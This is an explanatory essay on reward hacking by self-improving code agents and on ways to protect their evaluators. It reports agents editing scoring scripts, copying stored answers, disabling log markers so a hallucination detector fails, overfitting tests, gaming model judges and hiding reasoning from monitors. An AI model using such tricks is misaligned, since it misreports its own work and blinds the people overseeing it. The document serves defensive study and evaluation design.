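Acceptance gates can approve a bad change by luck, or because the harm it allows hasn't appeared yet. They can also approve a change that raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a shortcut as readily as a real improvement, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Shortcuts differ mainly in which part of the evaluation they exploit, and a score that combines success with robustness has more parts to exploit than a score for success alone.

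### Visible tests

A coding agent usually gets some tests so that it can check its own work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far those tests can overstate the quality of a program. They set 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). On average, a task had 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature, and 93 hidden tests that combined features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might use a query that did both. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the written specification. The gap between the two is

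Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several different models. They passed almost all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was roughly 43 to 48 points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under each of three search strategies. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 50 points between the JSON parser and the kernel. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

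Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program can handle each feature separately but fail on combinations because it is unfinished or has bugs. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary ones. Other cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs. The distinction matters less for a self-improving agent, because a loop that selects programs only by the visible score will keep both kinds.

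Searching for longer didn't reliably reduce the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings it grew in the later steps. The most severe cases persisted and often became worse. This is a problem for self-improvement, which depends on long runs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines the same problem in thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations. The agents optimised either algorithms or GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. They saw an easily computed measure of progress, while the researchers could also check the result on realistic tasks. The study describes reward hacking as a central way such systems fail, and says it can even make the true result worse.

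Agents can also overfit security tests. When Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on their secure-coding tasks, they repeatedly found agents whose code was tailored to the bugs in the training tasks. One assumed that every bug made the program read past the end of its memory while decoding text. Another had a preset series of fixes for programs that write past the end of their memory. These assumptions were right often enough on the training tasks for the agents to survive, but they were useless against other bugs. This probably explains why the Darwin Gödel Machine kept none of its security gain on unfamiliar kinds of crash.

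In one variant of Harmony Harness, the model that proposed changes could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the gate accepted any change that didn't lower the functional pass rate. On the 30 training tasks of SecRepoBench, this variant scored 100% for functionality, for security and for both together, while the original harness scored 46.7% for both together. But Yu and colleagues inspected the code from these runs and found that it wasn't secure. They concluded that none of the measured security would carry over to other tasks. The agent got these scores without tampering with anything. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit.

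The security score came from running real exploits rather than from a judge's opinion, but it measured only whether the code withstood particular exploits on particular tasks. Yu and colleagues blame the gate because it evaluated changes on the same tasks the changes were meant to fix. The raw error messages probably contributed too, since the security score became perfect even though the gate did not check security.

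### The evaluator's files and logs

If an agent can write to the files that produce its score, it can score well without passing any tests. Yu and colleagues tested this by running their system without the container and without restoring the scoring files. The agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the reported scores were then 100% on every measure.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether commercial coding agents would take similar opportunities. It gave them programming problems and let them edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking, and Google's Gemini CLI also showed misaligned behaviour. A model acting as judge detected the clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests revealed much more on SpecBench, perhaps because its programs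 are far larger and have many more features that can fail in combination.

Hard but realistic problems seem to be enough to lead models to cheat, even when the environment isn't designed to invite it. Shetty and Jain (2025) criticize an earlier benchmark for inviting cheating, since it gave models contradictory tasks to see whether they would cheat. They looked instead at GSO, a benchmark where models have to make real software faster, and found more and more cases in which frontier models exploited the evaluation's infrastructure or overfitted its tests.

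Agents can gain as much from reading the evaluator's files as from changing them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven ways in which evaluation failed during months of automatic prompt improvement, mostly for agents that review contracts. In early runs, the agents could open files, and they copied the expected answers from previous evaluation results left in their workspace. They passed all 47 cases in one test suite, but only 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Across six suites, agents with access to the answers always scored 100%, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Wahi noticed the copying only because the agents passed a faulty case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do.

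In long sessions, the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without calling the tool. For example, it would report that tests had passed when none had run. To see whether the system could fix this problem itself, Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual score with one that measured hallucination. An agent earned up to 1 point per task if its logs contained no invented tool calls. It could then earn up to another point for using tools in all of its calls to the model. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the search ran for 150 iterations.

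The evaluator detected invented tool calls using special markers that the harness added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by removing invented results from the model's output. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector could not catch the tool calls that the model was still inventing.

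The edit looked like routine cleanup because it replaced the markers with a tidier record of each call. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself. They say this kind of hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, so hiding it helped but didn't prevent the hacking.

Any harm audit that reads an agent's own logs has the same weakness. If the cache agent's audit counts deletions in the command log, an edit that stops the log from recording them will make the agent look harmless. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a gate will keep the edit if the audit's number improves.

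### A model as judge

A language-model judge has biases that have little to do with the task, and an improvement loop can find them by trial and error. In Wahi's system, part of the score depended on whether a judge rated an agent's explanation as matching a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain key terms, and the loop rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

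The exact size of that jump is doubtful because the number of explanations scored must have changed between the two measurements. The suites that scored reasoning separately had at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases up to 19 can give both 23.1% and 80.0%. Wahi's pass rates also come from single runs, all with models from one family. The example still shows how the loop gained points without improving the agent.

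Judges can be particularly poor at recognising robustness. Wahi compared a judge's ratings of software with those of human experts on a scale from 1 to 5. One program repeatedly claimed memory without releasing it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge rated its robustness 4 and the expert rated it 1. Another program contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 overall and praised its error handling as defensive. Using this judge's ratings as the robustness reward in a self-improvement loop would give the agent a strong incentive to hide errors instead of handling them.

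Sometimes the judge works correctly but the reference answers are wrong. In one case, a bug in the software that imported human feedback marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted its answer as an error because the answer disagreed with the reference. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt because that brought the agent's answers closer to the faulty reference.

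Model judges can still be useful, and the *EvilGenie* result suggests that they can be very good at spotting clear cheating. But judging a finished run is easier than judging inside a loop, where hundreds of edits can reveal what the judge prefers. High accuracy on finished runs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be inside a loop.

### The robustness measure itself

Many robustness tests count things that go wrong, so an agent can do better on them by attempting less. Take version A of the cache agent, which completes 90% of tickets but leaves the live entries alone on only 50%. Suppose that the gate requires 70%. The agent could meet this limit by refusing a random 40% of its tickets. Refused tickets do no damage, so its measured robustness would be

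0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Its success rate would drop to 54%. It would still damage live entries on half the tickets it accepted, so it would be no more careful than before. Some of the collapsed models in Loye and colleagues' experiments looked safe for a similar reason.

Refusing tickets would show better judgement if the agent refused those on which it was most likely to do damage. The damage rate on accepted tickets would then fall, whereas it would stay the same if the agent refused tickets at random. Overall rates of success and damage can't distinguish the two cases.

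Skipping steps is harder to notice than refusing, because the agent still finishes the task. Tests with injected faults can even reward it. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes five calls has a 67% chance of encountering at least one fault, while an agent that makes two has a 36% chance. Suppose three of the five calls are a message to the owner, a trial run and a check of the result. An edit that removes them will make the agent look more tolerant of faults only because it encounters fewer, and will also make it more dangerous in ways the fault test doesn't cover.

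*Kevin* (2025) describes an agent that did only the easy part of its work. The model learned through reinforcement learning to replace standard code with faster GPU kernels. Some tasks required it to merge several operations into one kernel. It merged the simple operations but left the computationally intensive one, the one worth optimising, to the standard library. Because the library is reliable, this shortcut is a safe way to produce correct results, and it passes correctness tests just as real work would. The researchers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that still used the library's operations.

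A smaller model used in earlier experiments had worse problems, often copying the standard code outright or keeping it as a fallback. The researchers argue that reward hacking becomes dominant when a task is too hard for the model, because hacked answers are then likely to be the only ones that earn any reward. Methods such as GRPO make this worse by rescaling rewards within each group of runs. In a group of eight, a lone successful hack gets more than three times the advantage that each success would get if five runs succeeded. The same would happen with a robustness test that a model could pass only by cheating.

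An agent can also remove whatever might fail. Shetty and Jain found that models removed features from software to fake gains in speed, and the same approach can fake security. A web service that rejects every uploaded file can't be attacked through an upload. Yu and colleagues tested their own system with planted bad edits, including one that sacrifices functionality for security by disabling the parts of a program that the exploit can reach. Functional tests will catch this if they cover the disabled part, but a feature with no test can disappear without lowering any score.

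Wahi describes an extreme case from a system that rated software. A loop rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the judge then produced text without any ratings. The surrounding software, which was built to tolerate such errors, filled in a 3 for everything. This was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's real answers were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop selected the empty instructions as the best. Wahi's system didn't measure robustness, but a judge that always answers 3 would also get perfect marks for consistency and for tolerance of reworded inputs.

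### Why a second term adds a second target

A loop gains from an error in either of the two measurements in a combined score, and how much it gains depends on the rule that combines them. The table below uses version A again, with success of 0.90 and robustness of 0.50. In the third column, an edit fakes perfect success. In the fourth, an edit fakes perfect robustness, for instance by hiding deletions from the log. The last column shows the better honest competitor, either version B or version C.

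| Rule | A, honest | A, fake success | A, fake robustness | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.775 (C) |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.57 (C) |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.72 (B) |
| Joint success | 0.40–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | at most 0.72 (B) |

A never wins by faking success, but it wins under every rule by faking robustness. Faking robustness would also let it win with a hard constraint, strict priority or the Tchebycheff rule, even though it would still damage live entries in half of its runs.

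Part of the difference arises because A's robustness had more room to rise, but the rules also matter. The minimum and the Tchebycheff rule push agents to improve the weaker measure, which also makes it the measure they gain most by faking. In a new self-improving agent, the weaker measure will often be robustness, whose tests tend to be newer and less complete than those for task success.

A second term can also make hacking harder. Without a robustness term, the loop can ignore live entries without having to fake anything. If the score counts only runs that pass both checks, a trick that defeats one may still fail the other and earn nothing. Suppose that a tenth of all tricks defeat the functional tests and a tenth defeat the exploit tests. If the two are independent, only 1% defeat both, and a joint success rate would reward only those. A weighted sum would reward any trick that raised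 one measure without lowering the other by as much. But the perfect scores from the Harmony Harness variant show that a loop can defeat both checks at once, so it would be unwise to assume independence.

Closing one gap may also just shift the gaming to another. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. They based the reward on an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses and used a complete one to measure the true result. In the main experiments, with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 at around step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, nearly 65% of the answers scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests while almost completely failing the complete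 ones.

The researchers also questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions at different points in training. It first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and finally at explaining what those tests missed. All three scores rose before hacking became common, and they predicted which versions of the model would later hack most. In one example, an early version solved a sorting problem properly, while a much later version submitted a fake solution and wrote that it would pass the tests without solving the problem.

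When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the weaknesses, the model switched to others that still earned a reward. When they replaced the flawed reward with the true one, the model stopped hacking openly but could still describe the weaknesses when asked. It quickly went back to hacking when they restored the flawed reward. These models had only one reward, for passing tests, and none of the studies so far compares hacking under one measured term with hacking under two. But a model that moves from one weakness to another within a single test program could presumably also move from a well-guarded success test to a poorly guarded robustness test.

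### Evidence of declining reward hacking

Self-improvement doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. The team overlaps with SpecBench's. The agent improves other code step by step, such as programs that train models or solve optimisation puzzles. It sees a public score for each attempt and chooses one final solution. AIDE² then grades the agent on data the agent never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if this grade rises.

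In one eight-day run, the loop produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested several agents on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection. Each agent tried to make kernels that ran faster in isolation. The researchers then used these kernels in training three neural networks to see how much of the speedup remained, and from this they worked out how often each agent had hacked its reward.

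| Agent | Share of test pairs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 steps | 39% |
| Final best agent, from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent built by human engineers | 39% |

No score in the loop measured this behaviour, so the fall is encouraging. It also can't come from a better model inside the research agents, because the loop ran them all on Gemini 3 Flash and changed only their harness. (The agent that wrote the changes used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7.)

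But the evidence is thin. There were only 38 pairs of a kernel and a network to train, so the percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 pairs. If the pairs counted as independent trials, the fall from 21 to 12 would be close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. The lead over the human-built agent is only three pairs. The figures also come from a single line of agents. Two other complete runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, but Srikanth and colleagues don't report hacking rates for them. The final agent still hacked its reward on nearly a third of the pairs.

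The result also doesn't show that self-improvement alone reduces hacking. No score measured hacking on kernels, but the private grade worked against something similar. An agent whose solutions looked good only on the public score would get a poor grade, and the loop would reject it. A loop that graded agents on the same scores they could see would lack this pressure. Zhao and colleagues found growing gaps in some longer searches, but this doesn't contradict the result, because their finding concerns an agent working longer on one program, whereas AIDE² changed the agent itself. The improved agent might still hack more in longer runs.

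Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction that the final agent adds to every request for code, telling the model that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. Another is a check that repeats the request when the model returns almost no code. A third mechanism, meant to avoid picking a solution that had scored well by luck, can't have contributed, because it never changed which solution the agent chose. If the instruction explains most of the fall, it may work less well for a model that follows its prompt less closely.

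The final agent had also changed part of its own evaluation. The hidden scoring script for one task crashed on all test cases whenever one failed, and the agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair presumably raised the agent's grade, and it suggests that the agent's code could affect scoring, in which case a less helpful patch might also have raised the grade.

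## Protecting the score from the agent it judges

AIDE²'s agent changed its own evaluation, and the change happened to be a repair. To avoid relying on luck, a builder should first stop the agent from altering its score directly, because no other protection works without that.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Yu and colleagues let their loop rewrite every file in the harness, including the code that calls the model, but no file that scores the harness. The system copies the evaluator, task definitions and tests before each edit and restores them afterwards. The container where the agent works never holds the reference solutions or the held-out tasks, so the agent can't read them. The evidence for isolation is strong, because the agents that rewrote the scoring script and the ones that copied Wahi's stored answers all ran without isolation.

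Tests that belong to the harness need different protection, because the loop can avoid failing a test by deleting it. Harmony Harness therefore compares each new version with its parent. If a named check has disappeared, it allows one chance to restore the check before rejecting the version.

Builders should also test the isolation. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran their evaluator behind container and network barriers and verified on every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

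Isolation stops an agent from reading or changing the evaluator, but the agent can still learn to satisfy a weak one. One variant earned perfect scores with insecure code while all of Yu and colleagues' protections were active.

### Hidden checks and held-out tasks

An agent can't easily tailor its work to a check it has never seen. Harmony Harness hides its exploits from the coding agent, but the model that edits the harness can still learn a lot about them from crash traces. Hiding a check therefore works best if its results are hidden too.

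This is why many systems divide their tasks into three sets. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes edits receives results only from a training set. Scores on a validation set determine which agents survive, and a test set stays unused until the search is over.

Without such a division, a loop can keep changes that make the agent worse. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a harness selected for its score on the training tasks achieved 35.0% joint success on new tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original harness. A gate that used new tasks would probably have rejected the change. However, Harmony Harness uses its training tasks to decide which changes to accept. Its good held-out scores show that this search generalised, but the gate did not ensure this. Yu and colleagues say that any acceptance rule, including theirs, needs validation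 on held-out tasks.

Small held-out sets provide weak evidence. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

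### Deterministic checks before model judges

Wahi's system follows a strict order of authority. If a mechanical check rejects an edit, no model can approve it. Before a model judge sees a proposed change to a prompt, ordinary code checks four things:

- whether it adds too many examples;
- whether it makes too many edits at once;
- whether it tells the agent to read files or run commands;
- whether the output will still have the required format.

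In about fifty rounds, these and later checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, including six that lowered the pass rate and three that instructed the agent to use files or commands. It is doubtful that the checks caught one of the 13, the prompt whose rating criteria had vanished, because Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Mechanical code caused that failure, so a deterministic check still needs testing. Wahi doesn't report how many bad edits got through.

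Code can also check a model's evidence. When the model in Harmony Harness explains a failure, it has to quote at least 24 characters from the run's logs. If the quotation isn't in the logs, the system prompts the model once more, and ignores the explanation if the second attempt also fails.

The best argument for deterministic checks is that they can measure the result itself, while a model judge often has only a description of it. Park and Choi gave an agent an open-ended task whose true result came from simulated users. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the result stayed the same or got worse. A strong model judge received the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Even so, 44% of the rounds it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success was visible in the work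 itself, the same judge accepted no false reports of progress.

This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, so the percentages are rough. But the contrast between the tasks makes sense. A program can query the cache to check whether a deleted entry was in use, but no judge, however capable, can determine this from the cache agent's transcript.

Some qualities, such as whether an explanation is sound, still need a model judge. Wahi rewrote one judge's instructions over four rounds without improving it. In the next round, Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score, and its exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain is five of 54 software directories, and another model had produced most of the reference ratings, but the change takes almost no effort.

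### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Isolation can fail in unexpected ways, so Wahi plants what he calls canary cases, whose expected answer no honest analysis could produce. An agent that gives this answer must have found it somewhere, so the builder can detect a leak without guessing how it happened. One case per suite is enough to start with.

The evidence for this method is a single incident, in which a faulty test case exposed the agents that had been copying stored answers. The method can't detect an edit that helps only on the practice tasks, and an agent that recognised the planted test case could deliberately fail it.

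Wahi treats a perfect score on the whole suite as the alarm. Monitoring the planted case directly would be safer, since an agent could copy nearly every answer but avoid the alarm by failing one ordinary case. The planted case's expected answer should also be impossible to guess. A random string of 12 characters would almost never cause a false alarm, whereas a yes-or-no answer would cause one half the time. The planted case shouldn't count towards the score that the loop maximises, because only a cheating agent could gain from it.

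### Rationing held-out results

Each time the loop receives a version's score on held-out tasks, it gains some information about those tasks. If the scores are exact, the loop could change how the agent handles one kind of ticket at a time and check whether the total score changes. After enough rounds, the agent would be fitted to the held-out tickets without ever having had access to them.

A worst-case calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the gate uses 500 independent held-out tickets. For a version chosen without any knowledge of them, the chance of scoring at least 10 points above its true rate is at most

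e^(−2 × 500 × 0.1²) = e^(−10),

or about 1 in 22,000. (This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by luck.) Now let the loop hear "accept" or "reject" after each test and use the answers to choose its next version. The first test involves one possible version, the second involves two, the third four, and so on. Ten tests involve up to 1,023 possible versions, so the chance that the loop ever submits one overrated by 10 points is at most 1,023/22,000, or about 5%. By the fifteenth test, the calculation guarantees nothing.

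Strict gates leak less information. If the builder replaces the tickets after the second acceptance, ten tests involve at most 55 possible versions, and the limit falls to 0.25%. A score on 500 tickets has 501 possible values, so exact scores leak far more, and the guarantee disappears at the third test. Real loops are unlikely to exploit the answers this well, but builders can also leak information by adjusting the loop after seeing its held-out results.

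Withholding measurements from an agent may not hurt its results much. When Park and Choi told their agent only whether each change had passed, its average result was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the measurements.

### A judge for overfitted edits

Held-out tests take a lot of compute, so a builder may want to discard suspicious edits before testing them. In Harmony Harness, a language model judges each edit by reading it and the stated reason for it, then returns a risk ρ between 0 and 1 that the edit merely fits the training tasks. The system rejects the edit if ρ exceeds a threshold. The judge doesn't see the failures that led to the edit. Yu and colleagues explain that almost any edit looks principled next to a real failure it addresses, so a judge that saw the failures would accept everything.

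To test this judge, they designed 11 overfitted edits in three grades of subtlety, plus four harmless edits that look suspicious:

| Group | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | 4 | A special repair for any project with "libpng" in its path |
| Built into the structure | 4 | A number of retries tuned to the training tasks |
| Hidden in the reasoning | 3 | A rule of thumb that holds only for the training tasks' mix of crashes |
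| Harmless controls | 4 | A general tool that happens to bear the benchmark's name |

The controls matter because a judge could catch the whole first group by rejecting anything that mentions the benchmark, but it would also reject useful tools.

The test starts from five real harnesses that the loop had accepted. Each appears once unchanged and once with each of the 15 edits, which makes 80 versions. The judge isn't told which versions were edited. It rates each version three times, for a total of 240 ratings, and the majority rating is used. Each edited version differs from its original by a single edit, so the length or style of the rest of the harness can't explain a difference in their ratings.

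For the first two groups, the edit itself shows that it is overfitted. For the other two, Yu and colleagues' design checks the label by running the harness with and without the edit and calculating

Δ_gap = (gain on training tasks) − (gain on held-out tasks).

If an edit helps the agent solve three more of the 30 training tasks but no more of the 60 held-out ones, its gap is 10 points, as expected for an overfitted edit. A general edit should have a gap near zero. The researchers relabel or drop any planted edit that fails this check.

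The paper describes the test's design but reports no detection rates, so readers can't tell whether the judge catches the subtle edits or how often it rejects useful ones. The test uses five harnesses, the minimum for a perfect record on one kind of edit to reach significance at the 5% level in a paired test. Yu and colleagues present the judge as a filter that takes few resources to run, for use before held-out testing, since it can be tested only on kinds of overfitting that people thought to plant.

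### Fixed or changing evaluators

Even a well-protected evaluator can become less useful over time. Once every version of the agent passes, the score no longer distinguishes between them, and a self-improvement loop run against the same checks for long enough will probably find their weaknesses. These are reasons to change the evaluator as the agent improves. The argument for keeping it fixed is that scores from different evaluators aren't comparable, and that an evaluator developed alongside the agent may gradually come to reward whatever the agent does well.

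Iacob and colleagues try to get the benefits of both. Their system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system divides the search into epochs and freezes the evaluator during each one. During an epoch, the loop also develops candidate evaluators and tests them on cases with known answers, such as software patches that people had accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these cases.

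The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator judged s cases correctly and f wrongly, its score is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which describes the accuracies consistent with that record. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator with 9 correct judgements out of 10 scores 0.64, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.80. A rival evaluator therefore can't win through a few lucky judgements. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed, so the new evaluator had little influence.

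On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the agent also had to pass ordinary tests, and the evolving evaluator reviewed its code. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 28 tasks, so the lead may be as small as two tasks. On Polyglot, the corresponding scores were 71.7% and 69.9%.

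The system also reduced a known bias towards papers written by AI. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers. Iacob and colleagues collected AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted 29–31% of AI papers and 32% of papers in the human dataset. But half the papers in that dataset had been accepted in reality, so the reviewer had become too strict with both groups.

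The results for writing papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the comparison system. One of the four came from the Red Queen system, but the gap remains without it, at 43.7% to 25.7%. No human reviewed the papers, so the evolved writer's may be better or just more persuasive to models.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward during reinforcement learning while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on creative writing and role-play. Every five training steps, a designer agent looks for faults in the reward by reading recent responses and their scores. It can propose changes to the criteria, to how each criterion produces a score, or to how the scores combine. For example, if a criterion against invented statistics hardly lowers a response's overall score, the designer could propose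 a separate penalty that lowers it more. The system scores the same recent responses with the current reward and with each proposal. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault without disturbing good scores, or keeps the current reward if none helps.

Three other models judged the quality reported in the table. The hacking rate counts patterns that the researchers defined in advance and hid from the designer.

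| Reward | Writing quality | Writing hacking rate | Role-play quality | Role-play hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.06 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.43 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.58 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.25 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model from the start with the final reward that EvoRS had reached. It scored only 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play, which suggests that changing the reward during training mattered, not just the quality of the final reward. But the gains in writing are small, and the researchers haven't tested the method on agents that use tools.

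EvoRS has weaker protection against drift than the Red Queen system. Its replay compares rewards on the model's own recent responses, with no independent set of correct answers. That may be acceptable for role-play, where correct answers hardly exist, but it would be risky for measuring harm. A harm check that changes should have to pass a test on runs where people have established what damage occurred. It will still learn to detect only the kinds of damage in those runs, so someone has to keep adding runs with new kinds.

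### Keeping the model's reasoning from graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives people a chance to notice cheating. The cache agent, for example, might write that the wildcard will pass because the script checks only stale entries. If an automated grader reads this reasoning and lowers the reward, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the wildcard or by no longer mentioning the script. If it keeps the wildcard and stops mentioning the script, it still gets the reward for a closed ticket, and people lose the warning.

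OpenAI aims not to grade its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The concern goes back to experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2025. Park and Choi summarise the experiments as showing that training can teach an agent to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning.

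The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's report that some graders had seen the reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of recent models during training. OpenAI found the evidence fairly reassuring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still kept the rule and is working on better ways to prevent such accidents.

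A loop that edits the harness can create the same pressure without any training. If the gate rejects every version whose reasoning looks suspicious, some versions will pass only because their prompts discourage the agent from explaining itself. It is probably better to have a monitor read the reasoning and alert a person, who can stop the loop and fix the weakness in the score.

Builders with access to the model's weights can also look for cheating that leaves no sign in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how training on each response would change the model. They sort the responses into two groups by the direction of that change, and a strong model inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which contains the hacks. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with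 the share of alarms that were correct. The method scored about 80% on logic and programming problems, while a monitor that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. The method became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, and the tests didn't involve agents acting over many steps.

### A checklist for the cache agent

The builder of the cache agent could put these protections together as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

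1. Store the grading script, the test tickets and the list of live entries on a machine that the agent can't access. Restore the script from a saved copy before each run, and have the cache server record deletions so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's log.
2. Try to read and change those files from the agent's account. Don't start the loop until every attempt fails.
3. Divide the tickets into 300 for practice, 500 for acceptance and 600 for the final test. The loop may see failures only on the practice tickets. Use different owners and naming schemes in the final test.
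4. Compare the whole cache before and after each run. Reject any version that deletes a live entry or makes another change the ticket didn't call for, and rank the rest by joint success.
5. Record refusals and the number of tool calls as well, so that a version can't look safer just by doing less.
6. Add a ticket that asks for a confirmation code the owner never sent. Store a random 12-character code as the expected answer and leave the ticket out of the score. If any version returns the code, stop the loop and look for the leak.
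7. Let a model judge read each edit for signs that it only suits the practice tickets. The judge may reject an edit or refer it to a person, but it can't overrule step 4.
8. Tell the loop only whether a version passed on the acceptance tickets. Replace those tickets after ten tests or the second acceptance, whichever comes first.
9. Keep the model's reasoning out of every score. A separate monitor may read it and alert the builder.
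10. When nearly every version passes, add harder tickets or a new check. Replace an old check only if the new one does better on runs where people have confirmed which entries were live, then score the surviving versions again.
11. Run the final test once, on the version chosen for use. If all 600 runs are clean, the true rate of live deletions is probably below 1 in 200 for tickets like these. Keep the rule about asking owners frozen throughout, and repeat the harm audit if the model changes.
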